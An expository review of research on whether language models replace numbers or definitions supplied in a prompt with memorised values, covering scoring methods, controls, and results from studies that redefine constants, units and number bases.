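# Whether language models override numbers given in the prompt with memorised facts

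## What is being tested, and how an answer is scored

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, one fragment at a time, what is likely to come next. Training adjusts its billions of internal weights to fit a very large body of text, and the weights end up storing many facts, such as that a minute has 60 seconds, π is about 3.14 and Warsaw is the capital of Poland. A user gives the model a prompt, which contains a question and often other material, such as instructions, a document or the output of another program. A number in the prompt may differ from the one the model memorised for the same quantity, for example because the user wants a calculation done under changed assumptions or attaches a price list published after training ended. The model can then base its answer on either number.

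*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) uses the standard terms "parametric knowledge" for what is stored in the model's weights and "contextual knowledge" for what is in the prompt. For single figures, this report uses plainer terms. The supplied value is the number or definition in the prompt, including any document or tool result placed there. The memorised value is the number or definition that the model learned in training and gives when the prompt supplies none.

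The prompt and a model's training usually agree, so a correct answer doesn't show which one the model used. If the prompt says a minute has 60 seconds and the model converts minutes correctly, the 60 could have come from either source. A test therefore has to make the two disagree. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) did this by editing passages. One passage said the United States declared war on Germany in 1917. The edited version replaced Germany with Taiwan, and the question asked whom the US fought in the First World War. The answer "Germany" can then only have come from training, and "Taiwan" only from the passage.

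An answer counts as an override if the model uses the memorised value when the prompt supplies a different one, and as adoption if it uses the supplied value, whether or not that value is true. Both terms describe where the answer came from, not whether it was right.

### Stipulations and assertions

When the prompt sets a value by instruction (a stipulation), overriding it is always a mistake. One task in *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) opens with "Redefine π as 462" and then asks for the first digit of π. The right answer is 4. The prompt makes no claim about circles that a model could doubt, so a model that answers 3 has not done what the user asked.

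An assertion is a supplied value offered as a fact about the world. A document that gives 45 mg as a drug's maximum daily dose may be correct and newer than the model's training data. It may also contain a misprint or a figure that somebody planted. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives an example of both situations. A model should accept the result of a recent World Cup final in the prompt over the outdated champion in its memory, but it should not accept a falsehood that arrives by prompt injection (text that an outsider slips into a prompt to steer the model).

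A prompt's wording does not always show whether a false statement is a premise to accept or an error to correct. Fouilhé and colleagues use a test prompt that states flatly that the capital of Poland is London and then asks for the capital of Poland, which a reader could take either way. Instructions can remove the ambiguity. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) give models a passage that contradicts what they learned. One task tells the models to answer only from the passage, and another tells them to answer only from their own knowledge, so the passage should determine the answer only in the first task. An override rate is therefore hard to interpret without the instruction that produced it.

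With assertions a model can err in opposite directions, and describing them requires one more term. The closed-book answer is the model's answer to the same question with no supplied value. Suppose the true maximum dose of a drug is 30 mg a day. One model's closed-book answer is 20 mg; it receives a correct document and still answers 20 mg, so it has ignored a number it should have used. Another model's closed-book answer is 30 mg; it receives a document with the misprint 45 mg and answers 45 mg, so it has accepted a number that is wrong. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, turn these into two conditional probabilities:

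- prior bias = P(final answer wrong, given that the document is right and the closed-book answer is wrong)
- context bias = P(final answer wrong, given that the document is wrong and the closed-book answer is right)

They measure both because a model that ignores every document gets full marks on a test made only of false documents. Likewise, a model that copies whatever figure is in its prompt gets full marks on a test made only of redefinitions, but that score doesn't show how it handles a misprinted dose.

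### The 100-second minute

*Pitfalls of Scale* (Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025) includes a marathon question in which the prompt redefines a minute to have 100 seconds. A runner covers 42 km at 170 metres per minute, and the model has to give the time in seconds.

The run takes 42,000 ÷ 170 = 247.06 minutes. From there the two sources part:

- with the supplied value, 247.06 × 100 ≈ 24,706 seconds
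- with the memorised value, 247.06 × 60 ≈ 14,824 seconds

The order of the steps makes no difference. A model might first convert the speed, getting 1.7 metres per second with the new minute or 2.83 with the ordinary one. Dividing 42,000 metres by those speeds gives the same two totals. The final figure therefore identifies which conversion factor the model used, even if it shows no working.

All remaining replies go into a third category, "other". A model might answer 247 because it did not convert, or 2,471 because it dropped a zero. It might also refuse to redefine a minute, or return nothing. A person would guess from 2,471 that the model used 100 and then made a mistake, but scoring uses only the final answer, so the reply still counts as "other".

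The example works because its two answers are far apart, and test designers have to ensure this. If the prompt redefined π as 3.5 and asked for its first digit, the answer would be 3 whether the model used the prompt or its memory, so the item couldn't show which one it used.

### Four controls

An answer of 14,824 seconds looks like an override, but whether it counts as one depends on how the same model answers four companion prompts. The velk in the table is a unit invented for this test.

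| Control | Prompt | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book question | The runner question, with no definition of a minute | 14,824 s |
| True value supplied | A minute redefined to have 60 seconds, then the runner question | 14,824 s |
| Comprehension check | A minute redefined to have 100 seconds, then "How many seconds are in two minutes?" | 200 s (120 s from memory) |
| Invented unit | A velk defined as 100 seconds, and a runner who covers 170 metres per velk | 24,706 s |

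The closed-book question checks whether the model has memorised a value that it could give instead of the one in the prompt. A model has almost certainly memorised the length of a minute, but it may not have memorised a drug dose or a company's revenue. Fouilhé and colleagues therefore also ask each of their questions without the false statement. Otherwise, a researcher could not tell whether a model that rarely gives the memorised answer is following the prompt closely or never learned the fact.

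The closed-book answer also determines what counts as memorised, even if that answer is wrong. If the model whose closed-book answer was 20 mg is given a document with 45 mg and still answers 20 mg, it has overridden the document, but a scorer who compares the reply with the reference figure of 30 mg will label it "other". One closed-book question may not be enough to establish what the model has memorised, because models can change their answer when the question is reworded and tend to agree with whatever a yes/no question suggests. Sun and colleagues count a belief as the model's own only if it survives every rewording and the model also rejects the alternative.

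Supplying the true value in the prompt tests whether a model can handle the prompt's format when the two numbers agree. Any added sentence can cause errors. For example, the model may mishandle an instruction that begins with "Redefine", or fail to find one number in a long passage. If it still fails when the prompt supplies the true value of 60 seconds, the conflict did not cause the failure. Longpre and colleagues include this control by keeping only the questions that a model answered correctly with the unaltered passage, then examining its answers to those questions after the edit. Without such a control, a study cannot attribute failures, especially those in the "other" category, to the conflict between the two numbers. Passing the control proves little by itself, though, because a model could answer from memory without using the passage.

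A comprehension check is a very simple question that tests whether the model can apply the new definition. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), which made such checks a routine part of its tests, requires a question whose answer differs between the usual rule and the changed one. A model that answers 200 for two minutes but 14,824 for the marathon applied the definition in the check and failed to carry it through the longer calculation. A model that answers 120 for two minutes used the ordinary minute from the start. Both overrode the supplied value, but only the first model showed that it could apply the definition. Without a check, a badly worded instruction would produce the same wrong marathon answer. The check question should also require slightly more than copying. Stringli and colleagues ask about two minutes because the prompt already states how many seconds are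 in one.

Using an invented unit keeps the arithmetic the same but removes the memorised value. Without this comparison, a drop in accuracy after a redefinition could come from harder or stranger arithmetic, so researchers cannot attribute it to memory. That may seem unlikely when a minute is redefined as 100 seconds, because multiplying by 100 is easier than multiplying by 60. But Stringli and colleagues also redefine a minute as 500 million seconds and as minus 50 seconds, and a model could make mistakes with a negative duration whatever the unit was called.

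*MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) uses the closest equivalent for whole documents. It replaces the people, places, dates and quantities in encyclopedia passages with fictitious ones of the same kind, under rules that keep totals adding up and events in order. Accuracy may drop on the altered passages because unfamiliar material is harder to reason about, or because the model skips the reasoning and recites a stored answer. *MemoReason* therefore counts an error as recitation only if the wrong answer matches the original, factual one. The same caution applies to the velk, since a strange word may itself lower accuracy, so that control is most informative when the model passes it.

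A model that passes all four checks can do the sum and has registered the definition. If it still answers 14,824 seconds when the marathon question defines a minute as 100 seconds, by far the most likely source of that answer is the memorised 60-second minute.

### From answers to rates

Scoring sorts each reply into three bins: supplied, memorised, other. Longpre and colleagues report the shares of all three, and condense two of them into a memorization ratio,

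M = p<sub>o</sub> / (p<sub>o</sub> + p<sub>s</sub>),

where p<sub>o</sub> is the share of replies that give the original (memorised) answer and p<sub>s</sub> the share that give the substitute (supplied) one. Stringli and colleagues report an anchoring rate, the share of all redefinition questions to which the model gives the answer that was correct before the redefinition.

The anchoring rate and the memorization ratio can differ a lot. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with 20 memorised answers, 20 supplied ones and 60 others. The anchoring rate is 20%, but the memorization ratio is 0.5 because it leaves out the 60 other answers, so it doesn't show that the model mostly gave neither the memorised nor the supplied answer. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024) point out in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* that the ratio is also not very informative about questions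 where the model may not know the original answer.

The anchoring rate depends on whether refusals are counted in the total. Stringli and colleagues split their "completely wrong" replies into real errors, blanks and refusals, because a model that refuses a redefinition may be resisting manipulation, and its refusal doesn't show whether it could do the calculation. If 50 of the 60 other replies in the imagined test were refusals, the model attempted only 50 questions, and its anchoring rate among those was 40%.

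When the model answers in free form, that is, in its own words, a grader sorts the reply into a bin by finding the final number and comparing it with the two reference answers. Researchers often use a second language model as the grader, and Stringli and colleagues tell theirs to overlook differences due to rounding. This is harmless for the marathon item but less so for another, which redefines a hectare as 10,500 square metres instead of 10,000 and asks for the area of a triangular plot with a base of 300 metres and a height of 350. The plot measures 5 hectares by the supplied value and 5.25 by the memorised one, close enough that a lenient grader could confuse them.

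A grading model has memorised facts too, so it may mark an answer wrong for being false in the world even when the answer agrees with the passage the tested model was told to follow. Sun and colleagues saw this happen and turned most of their free-text tasks into multiple choice.

Multiple choice makes grading trivial but changes the test. The marathon question might come with four options: 247, 2,471, 14,824 and 24,706. The list includes the memorised answer, 14,824, so the model only has to recognise that it fits what it learned about minutes. In free form, the model would have to calculate that figure itself, using the 60 it learned. Stringli and colleagues suggest that seeing the usual value pulls a model back towards it.

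Listing answer options can also raise the override count in two simpler ways. A model that guesses among four options will pick the memorised one a quarter of the time, so 40 guesses in 100 questions yield about 10 overrides that have nothing to do with memory. And a model whose own calculation gives an unlisted figure has to pick one of the options, so a reply that would have been scored as "other" falls into one of the remaining categories. The list also includes the supplied answer, so adoption may rise too.

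Two-way scoring allows only two outcomes, the memorised answer or the supplied one. The π question in *Inverse Scaling* offers only 3 and 4. Fouilhé and colleagues, as a cross-check on their free-form scoring, compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the memorised and supplied answers and record whichever is higher. Under both methods, a model that cannot work out the answer is still counted as following either memory or the prompt. Override rates from free-form, four-option and two-way tests are therefore not directly comparable, even for the same model and the same redefinition.

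## Experiments that redefine constants and units of measure

Redefining a constant or a unit creates the simplest form of conflict between a prompt and a model's memorised facts. The best-known early test of this kind came from a contest.

### The "Redefine" task

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest to find tasks on which language models do worse as they get larger. It drew 99 submissions, and the organisers gave prizes to 11. Xudong Shen won one of them with "Redefine", the source of the π = 462 question. The data set has 1,244 questions, each with two possible answers, one for the usual meaning and one for the new meaning. People find the questions trivial, and crowd workers agreed with the intended answer on every question in a random sample.

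*Inverse Scaling* gives results for several series of models, including OpenAI's GPT-3 and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. The curves are noisy, but in every series the largest model did worse than the smallest. The smallest model in each series scored above 50%, the score expected from guessing, and in more than half the series the largest scored 50% or lower. A score well below 50% means that the model picks the memorised answer more often than it would by guessing.

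The organisers attribute the decline to a "strong prior", meaning that larger models rely more on what they learned in training and less on the prompt. Their tests of a series of Anthropic models at 15 points during training provide some support. As training went on, accuracy on Redefine rose in the smaller models, but rose and then fell in the larger ones. A model's size stays the same during training and only the amount of text it has trained on grows, so the later fall fits the idea that more training makes usual meanings harder to override.

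The smallest models scored surprisingly well, given how little they could do. They may have been copying from the prompt. "Redefine π as 462" contains a 4 and no 3, so a model that tends to repeat what it has just read will pick the right answer without applying the definition. If so, part of the decline in scores as models get larger comes from reduced copying rather than a lost ability.

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, used the contest's data to test whether accuracy recovers in still larger models. They tested Google's PaLM, whose largest version had 540 billion parameters (internal weights) and used about five times as much training computation as the largest contest models. On six of the 11 tasks, accuracy fell with size and then rose again. On four others, including Redefine, it did not recover.

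Wei and colleagues suggest that the recoveries happen when a task contains an easier "distractor" task. Small models can do neither task, so they guess, while medium-sized models do the distractor and large ones do the real task. For Redefine, the distractor would presumably be the same question with the usual meaning. But the smallest models scored above chance on Redefine, so the explanation doesn't fit them well.

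They also tried putting one solved example before each question. This raised the largest PaLM model's accuracy on Redefine, but only to roughly the same level as the smaller models. Adding written-out reasoning to the example raised the largest model's accuracy by about 6 percentage points and didn't help the others. The same change produced large gains on most of the other tasks they examined closely. When the contest organisers tested Gopher, more examples similarly raised accuracy at every size, but the larger versions still did worse than the smaller ones.

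Redefine also includes changes of meaning other than new values for constants, so its scores mix the two. Wei and colleagues' worked example for the task tells the model to view numbers as text and not to compute, then asks for the first digit of 998+109. The answer is 9 if the expression is read as text and 1 if it is treated as a sum, which is 1,107.

*Inverse Scaling* includes results from GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, for five of the tasks, but not for Redefine. The closest of the five to Redefine is Memo Trap, which asks for a famous quotation with a different last word. GPT-4 scored below chance on Memo Trap and below every GPT-3 model, so its much greater ability had not made it better at departing from memorised text.

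### Fifteen constants and sixteen units

Stringli and colleagues extended the idea from first digits to physics problems. Their 15 constants include π, the speed of light, Avogadro's number, the square root of 2, infinity and zero. Each constant gets five redefinitions, shown here for π:

| Type of redefinition | New meaning of π |
|---|---|
| Close value | 4.5 |
| Distant value | 500 |
| Unrealistic value | −10 |
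| Swap with a constant of similar size | The golden ratio, about 1.618 |
| Swap with a constant of very different size | Planck's constant, about 6.626 × 10⁻³⁴ |

Questions come at three levels. The first usually asks for the first non-zero digit of the constant, the second for a short calculation such as π times 3, and the third for the answer to a problem with several steps, such as "What is the Earth's surface area?" for π. There are 225 questions about redefined constants. The 16 units, from the minute to the light-year, have three new values each and no swaps, which adds 144 questions.

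The published version of Stringli and colleagues' paper covers 19 models from Meta, Mistral, Anthropic, Cohere and Amazon. The first version covered 18. It lacked Claude 3.7 Sonnet and listed Claude 2's results under the name of the newer Claude Sonnet. Every model answered in free-form and multiple-choice formats, with three styles of prompt. Zero-shot prompts contain only the redefinition and the question, few-shot prompts add solved examples that also use redefined values, and chain-of-thought prompts add "Let's think step by step".

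The study includes two of the four controls described for the marathon question. Each model also answers the questions without a redefinition, and the first level checks comprehension. The study lacks the other two controls, a prompt that "redefines" a constant as its true value and a prompt with an invented constant. So when a model's response matches neither reference answer, it is hard to tell whether the conflict or the strange numbers caused the error.

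A swap, such as "Redefine π as the Planck's constant", gives the model only the name of a constant, so the model has to recall the value from memory. Other redefinitions, such as "Redefine π as 500", supply the number in the prompt. Swaps therefore test whether the model can use one memorised value in place of another, which is quite different from testing whether it uses a number the user supplies.

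Models did worse when two constants were swapped than when one was given an unrealistic value. With zero-shot prompts and free-form answers, the 19 models together gave the original answer to 20% of the hardest questions when the constant had an unrealistic value, and to 37% when it was swapped with a very different constant. Stringli and colleagues suggest that naming two constants makes both of their usual values more prominent. The extra step of recalling the second value could also be enough to explain the difference.

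### Whether larger models override more

Stringli and colleagues mainly argue that larger models hold on to memorised values more. The table shows the evidence they stress most, the results on third-level questions after a constant is swapped with a very different one. Each cell covers 15 questions, and all prompts are zero-shot. The last column gives the number of free-form overrides divided by the number of questions the model answered correctly before the redefinition.

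| Model | Correct before redefinition | Overrides, free-form | Overrides, multiple choice | Free-form overrides ÷ correct before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 8 | 3 (20%) | 3 (20%) | 38% |
| Llama 70B | 12 | 5 (33%) | 11 (73%) | 42% |
| Llama 405B | 11 | 8 (53%) | 14 (93%) | 73% |
| Mistral 7B | 5 | 4 (27%) | 3 (20%) | 80% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 10 | 7 (47%) | 11 (73%) | 70% |
| Mistral Large (123B) | 8 | 11 (73%) | 10 (67%) | 138% |

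In free form, the figures for Meta's three Llama models, whose names give their size in billions of parameters, rise with size from 20% to 33% to 53%. This rise could be due to chance, because the percentages represent only three, five and eight of the same 15 questions. If size made no difference, each question on which two models disagreed would be equally likely to go either way. The gap between five and eight requires at least three disagreements. Even with exactly three, the case most favourable to a real effect, all would go the same way by chance one time in four. The gap between the smallest and largest models would arise by chance at least one time in 16.

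The multiple-choice results are much firmer. By the same reasoning, a gap of 3 against 14 would arise by chance less than once in 250 times. However, guessing among the four options would yield about four original answers in 15, more than Llama 8B's three. The gap may therefore arise because the small model can't do the problems and the large one recognises the original answer in the list.

The rise with size is also confined to hard questions in the Llama family. Adding the unrealistic values and the distant swaps together gives 60 questions at the first two levels and 30 at the third:

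| Model | Free-form overrides, levels 1 and 2 (of 60) | Free-form overrides, level 3 (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 7 | 5 |
| Llama 70B | 8 | 7 |
| Llama 405B | 5 | 12 |
| Mistral 7B | 17 | 8 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 19 | 10 |
| Mistral Large | 26 | 19 |

Llama 405B has the fewest overrides in its family on the easier questions and the most on the hard ones. In the Mistral family, overrides increase with model size at both difficulty levels. With multiple choice, however, Mistral Large has slightly fewer overrides on the easier questions than the smaller Mistral models (21 of 60, compared with 24 each).

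#### What a model has to fall back on

A model can only fall back on an answer it can produce. Before any redefinition, Mistral 7B solved five of the 15 third-level problems and Llama 70B solved 12, so Mistral 7B had far fewer chances to give the original answer, however loosely it followed the prompt.

The last column of the first table roughly corrects for this. Among the Llama models, the difference between 8B and 70B almost disappears (38% and 42%), while 405B is still much higher at 73%. The Mistral figures don't rise steadily with model size, since the smallest model has 80% and the middle one 70%.

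Mistral Large's 138% should be impossible, because Stringli and colleagues define an anchored reply as one that was correct before the redefinition and incorrect after it. The model solved only eight of the original problems but has 11 replies counted as anchored. Command Light, a small Cohere model, solved none of the 15 and still has two. The cause seems to be that the scoring compares each reply with a reference answer, not with the same model's earlier answer. A model may get a problem wrong the first time and right the second. The grader may also be lenient, or the question may have an answer that doesn't depend on the constant. The corrected figures are therefore only a rough guide.

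The same problem affects a second argument for the claim. Across all 19 models, the share of third-level problems that a model solved before redefinition correlates with how often it overrides the prompt on the distant swaps (0.67 in free form and 0.75 in multiple choice, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Stringli and colleagues conclude that more capable reasoners anchor more. But a model that can't solve the original problem will seldom give the original answer, so some correlation would appear even if all models were equally likely to ignore the prompt. At the first level, where most models solve the original problems, the correlation for assigned values is close to zero or negative.

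Applying the rough correction to all 19 models reverses the pattern, with the stronger models overriding less relative to the number of original problems they solved. The eight models that solved at least ten of the 15 original problems had 92 correct answers between them before redefinition and 54 overrides afterwards, or 59 overrides per 100 correct answers. The other 11 models had 55 correct answers and 51 overrides, or 93 per 100.

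#### Refusals in the smaller Llama models

Llama 8B also has fewer overrides because it often refused to answer. On the third-level questions after a distant swap, it refused four of the 15 in free form, while the two larger Llama models refused one each. Leaving refusals out changes its rate there only from 20% to 27%. At the easier levels the effect is much larger:

| Overrides after a distant swap, refusals left out (free-form) | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
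|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 50% | 40% | 27% |
| Llama 70B | 33% | 14% | 36% |
| Llama 405B | 27% | 7% | 57% |

At the first two levels, larger Llama models overrode the redefinition less often than smaller ones. These percentages are based on very few replies (Llama 8B attempted only six of the level 1 questions), but they don't support the idea that larger models are less able to accept a new definition.

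The number of correct third-level replies can also be calculated from the refusal figures. Llama 8B gave three original answers and one correct answer, Llama 70B gave five of each, and Llama 405B gave eight original answers and two correct ones. The memorization ratio, which counts only those two kinds of reply, is therefore 0.75, 0.50 and 0.80 respectively. It doesn't rise steadily with model size, though the 8B figure is based on only four replies.

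The evidence supports a narrower claim than the paper's. On problems with several steps, larger models give the original answer more often, in good part because they are better at reaching it. This is still a practical problem. Llama 8B usually fails by refusing or by giving a number that matches neither the original answer nor the correct one, while Llama 405B usually fails by giving the original answer, which is harder for a user to notice because it would be right under the standard definitions.

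### Questions with two defensible answers

Some of the answers marked wrong in these tests are arguably right. Redefining the symbol π in a prompt doesn't change the size of the Earth. Its surface area is still about 510 million square kilometres, which a model may have memorised and can give without using π. To be marked correct, the model has to put the new value of π into the formula 4πr². This gives an area of about minus 1.6 billion square kilometres if π is −10, and about 10⁻¹⁹ square metres if π is Planck's constant.

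Several other third-level questions have the same difficulty:

- The question for √2 asks for the diagonal of a square with sides of 5. The diagonal has a length that anyone could measure, whatever value the prompt gives to √2.
- The question for infinity asks for the horizontal asymptote of a function, the level that its curve approaches. That level is 5, and it isn't clear how it should change if infinity is "redefined as 100".
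- The question for zero asks for a limit as x approaches 0. It uses the numeral, while the redefinition concerns the word.
- The question for the permittivity of the vacuum (a constant that appears in the law of electric force) asks for the force between two charges. A common form of that law uses a different constant, so a model can solve the problem by a standard method and never meet the redefined one.

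In one question at the second level, an electron has a charge of −e and the model must give the charge of two electrons. The answer −2e is correct before and after any redefinition.

A model that gave the ordinary answer to the Earth question and the four in the list would have an anchoring rate of 33% without ignoring any instruction that clearly applied. That is as high as Llama 70B's entire free-form rate on the distant swaps. The ambiguity can't explain most of Llama 405B's 14 overrides out of 15 in multiple choice, because at least nine of them must come from the other ten questions. But it makes small differences between models even harder to interpret, since a more capable model might be more likely to assume that a question about the Earth refers to the real Earth.

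Stringli and colleagues did not test people on their questions. They rely on the finding in *Inverse Scaling* that such tasks are easy for humans, but that paper found perfect agreement on Redefine's questions, which ask for simple things such as the first digit of π. People would probably not agree so completely on the surface area of the Earth.

Most third-level questions about constants also don't mention the constant. To apply the redefinition, a model has to recall the formula, notice that the constant appears in it and substitute the new value. When a constant had an unrealistic value and answers were free-form, Llama 405B never gave the original answer at the first two levels, but did so for four of 15 questions at the third. In multiple choice, it gave the original answer to no questions at the first level, two at the second and eight at the third. Most of these overrides came at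 the level where questions rarely name the constant, although the longer problems there also differ in other ways.

### Examples, step-by-step working and refusals

None of the three prompt styles removed overrides. On the third-level questions after a distant swap, few-shot prompts gave the lowest anchoring rate for half of the models. This makes sense, because solved examples with redefined values show the model what "redefine" means. Asking for step-by-step working didn't help with constants, which is consistent with PaLM's small gain on Redefine when its example included reasoning. If a model writes down the usual value in its first step, careful working afterwards leads to the wrong answer.

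The differences between the three prompt styles were modest. For an average model, the best and worst styles were 16 percentage points apart, or two or three questions out of 15. Chance alone would produce some gap between the best and worst of three short tests, so for most of these models there is little reason to prefer one style on this evidence.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the only model that Stringli and colleagues also ran as a reasoning model, meaning one trained to write out a long chain of working before it answers. Switching this mode on lowered the anchoring rate slightly in some cases and otherwise made almost no difference. They conclude that even advanced reasoning doesn't help the model follow a redefinition. That is a strong conclusion to draw from one model on sets of 15 questions, some of them ambiguous. For example, more reasoning wouldn't necessarily lead a model to the negative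 surface area that one question expects for the Earth.

Solved examples had a clearer effect on refusals. Among Llama 8B's free-form replies that matched neither reference answer, the share of refusals fell from 56% with zero-shot prompts to 2% with few-shot prompts. For Llama 70B, the share fell from 39% to zero. Seven of the 19 models never refused under any prompt.

Stringli and colleagues also report that larger models refuse less, which they interpret as false confidence. Refusal shares do fall with size in the Llama models, from 56% to 39% to 1%, but not in the Mistral models, where they are 7%, 18% and 16% from smallest to largest. Some of the underlying percentages mean very little. For example, Mistral Large has a refusal share of 100% for first-level questions after a distant swap because only one of its replies fell outside the two reference answers, and that reply was a refusal.

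A refusal may protect against manipulation, but it is a failure for a user who wants a calculation under changed assumptions. Because the failure is obvious, the user can add an example or rephrase the request, and won't use a wrong figure.

### Lower rates for units

Models overrode redefined units less often than redefined constants. On third-level questions with unrealistic values and free-form answers, the 19 models together gave the original answer 10% of the time for units and 20% for constants. Stringli and colleagues suggest that people don't use the actual values of units much in calculations. That seems unlikely for values such as 60 seconds in a minute or 1,000 grams in a kilogram.

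A better explanation lies in the questions themselves. A question about a redefined minute nearly always mentions minutes, which points the model to the new definition. The answer also depends on the conversion factor. A model can recall the Earth's surface area, but it has to calculate how many seconds a particular runner needs for 42 km because there is no well-known figure.

The text of the paper states that larger models override redefined units more, whatever the answer format. Its own figures for the two bigger changes of value don't bear this out. They show the following numbers of overrides on the 16 third-level questions, with zero-shot prompts:

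| Model | Distant value, free-form | Unrealistic value, free-form | Distant value, multiple choice | Unrealistic value, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 2 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Llama 70B | 4 | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Llama 405B | 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Mistral 7B | 3 | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 5 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| Mistral Large | 2 | 2 | 9 | 7 |

In free-form answers, the largest Llama has as many overrides as the smallest, and the largest Mistral has fewer than the smallest. Multiple-choice counts are higher but don't consistently rise or fall with model size. The scoring problem also appears here, as Llama 8B solved only one of these 16 problems with ordinary units, yet four of its replies match the ordinary answers after the redefinition to unrealistic values.

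Chain-of-thought prompts may help more with units than with constants. With zero-shot and few-shot multiple-choice prompts, models that were better at the original third-level problems tended to override some of the redefinitions more often. With chain-of-thought prompts, this correlation disappeared or became slightly negative. Stringli and colleagues take this as a sign that writing out the working helps capable models apply a new unit. The evidence is indirect because a correlation across models can change without a large fall in the number of overrides.

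The strangeness of a new value can greatly affect a small model's free-form answers. Mistral 7B was asked questions such as how many seconds there are in two minutes. In free form, it never gave the ordinary answer when the new values were merely far from the usual ones, such as 500 million seconds to a minute. It gave the ordinary answer to ten of 16 questions when the values were unrealistic, which mostly meant negative, such as minus 50 seconds. In multiple choice, it gave six ordinary answers for the distant values and four for the unrealistic ones. Users are far more likely to supply an updated price or a different conversion factor than a negative minute, so the rates for unrealistic values may not carry over to real use.

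Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most recent model in the study, very rarely overrode the prompt when given an actual number. It was released in early 2025 and tested here without its reasoning mode. In 192 attempts across both answer formats, it never gave the original answer to a unit question with a distant or unrealistic value. On constants with unrealistic values, it gave the original answer five times in 90. Most of its overrides came after swaps. With free-form answers, it gave the original answer to six of the 15 third-level questions after a distant swap, and to five of the 15 that asked for little more than a first digit.

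A model with a low anchoring rate may still have made other mistakes in using the new value. But the contrast between assigned numbers and swaps suggests that, by early 2025, a strong model seldom ignored a number stated outright in the prompt, though it still had trouble when the prompt only named another constant. The other 18 models are older, and all 19 are well behind the leading models of late 2026, so their override rates are not estimates for current systems.

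## Experiments that redefine operators, number systems and problem conditions

A prompt can change a rule as well as a value, for example by setting a sum in base 9, redefining a logical operator or adding an unusual condition to a familiar mathematics problem. The model then needs a different procedure to reach the answer. If it follows the usual one anyway, it still overrides the prompt, but it does so with a memorised method, and the prompt may contain no changed number. Only some of these tests therefore bear directly on numbers, as the rest concern definitions.

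### Addition in other bases

In base 9, a column carries over when it reaches nine, instead of ten as in the usual base 10, and there is no digit 9. To add 27 and 35 in base 9, we first add 7 and 5 to get twelve, which is one nine and three left over, so we write 3 and carry 1. The next column is 2 + 3 + 1 = 6, so the answer is 63, whereas in base 10 it is 62.

In 2023, Wu and colleagues gave four models 1,000 two-digit sums in each of five bases. The table shows the percentage that GPT-4, the strongest of the four, got right.

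| GPT-4 | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums | 82.3 | 23.4 | 100 | 38.4 | 63.0 |
| Sums, step by step | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| Sums, step by step, after 16 solved examples | 99.9 | 88.4 | 99.9 | 86.9 | 88.7 |
| Comprehension check | 98.0 | 90.0 | 100 | 91.0 | 100 |

The comprehension check asks for the next whole number after a given one. In base 9, for example, 20 comes after 18. GPT-4 answered 90% of these questions correctly in base 9, so it usually took the base into account, but it then got most of the sums wrong. The check also includes numbers that need no carrying, such as 23, which is followed by 24 in both base 9 and base 10. A model that ignores the base will get these right, so the check is less convincing for weaker models. Google's PaLM 2, for example, scored 53.5% in base 9, which is little evidence that it understood.

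Anthropic's Claude 1.3 got 99.8% of the sums right in base 10 and 0.2% in base 9. Some sums have the same answer in both bases (21 + 34 is 55 in either), so a model that added in base 10 would still get those right. Claude's base 9 score suggests that the test contained very few of them.

These figures are accuracies, not override rates, because a wrong answer in base 9 might be the base-10 sum or a slip in carrying. *Benchmarking Abstract and Reasoning Abilities Through A Theoretical Perspective* (2025) gives an example of a slip. DeepSeek-V3 was asked to add 411 and 421200 in base 5. The right answer is 422111, and the base-10 sum would be 421611. DeepSeek-V3 answered 422211, which has one wrong digit and does not come from base-10 addition. Three-way scoring would count it as "other".

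Comparing the unusual bases with each other gives better evidence that memory matters. Bases 9 and 11 are the closest to base 10, yet all four models did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use and which probably appear far more often in training text. Adding in base 8 is about as hard as adding in base 9, so difficulty can't explain why GPT-4 scored 82% in base 8 and 23% in base 9. The gap is at least as much a sign of too little practice as of memorised base-10 facts overriding the prompt. GPT-4 may have learned a good procedure for base 8 and a poor one for base 9, without falling back on base 10 in either case.

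The gap between base 10 and bases 9 and 16 widened with longer sums. When GPT-4 worked step by step on four-digit numbers instead of two-digit ones, its accuracy fell from 98% to 83% in base 10, from 39% to 15% in base 9 and from 74% to 9% in base 16. Wu and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had memorised base-10 results, which would not be much harder to recall for longer sums. The same pattern would appear if the model used a procedure that made more errors per column in bases 9 and 16 than in base 10.

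Solved examples helped a great deal, as they did with refusals in the study of redefined constants. With 16 examples, GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 rose from 39% to 88%. A single example raised accuracy in bases 8 and 9 but lowered it from 57% to 26% in base 11 and from 74% to 49% in base 16, perhaps because those last two bases use letters as extra digits.

Another of their tests is closer to redefining a constant, because it changes only one number. It describes an invented programming language that is identical to Python except that it numbers the items in a list from 1 instead of 0. In Python, item 1 of the list 7, 8, 9 is 8, and in the invented language it is 7. GPT-4, working step by step, predicted the output of 74% of the programs under Python's rule and 25% under the new one, although it got 91% on a check with very simple programs. The changed number doesn't appear in the programs,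 so the model has to keep applying it at every line, much as the harder questions about π require it to use a new value that isn't in the question.

### Newer models and unfamiliar bases

Later models closed at least part of this gap. *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025) gave models number puzzles in several bases. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each failed at least one, while OpenAI's later models GPT-4o and o1-mini solved them all.

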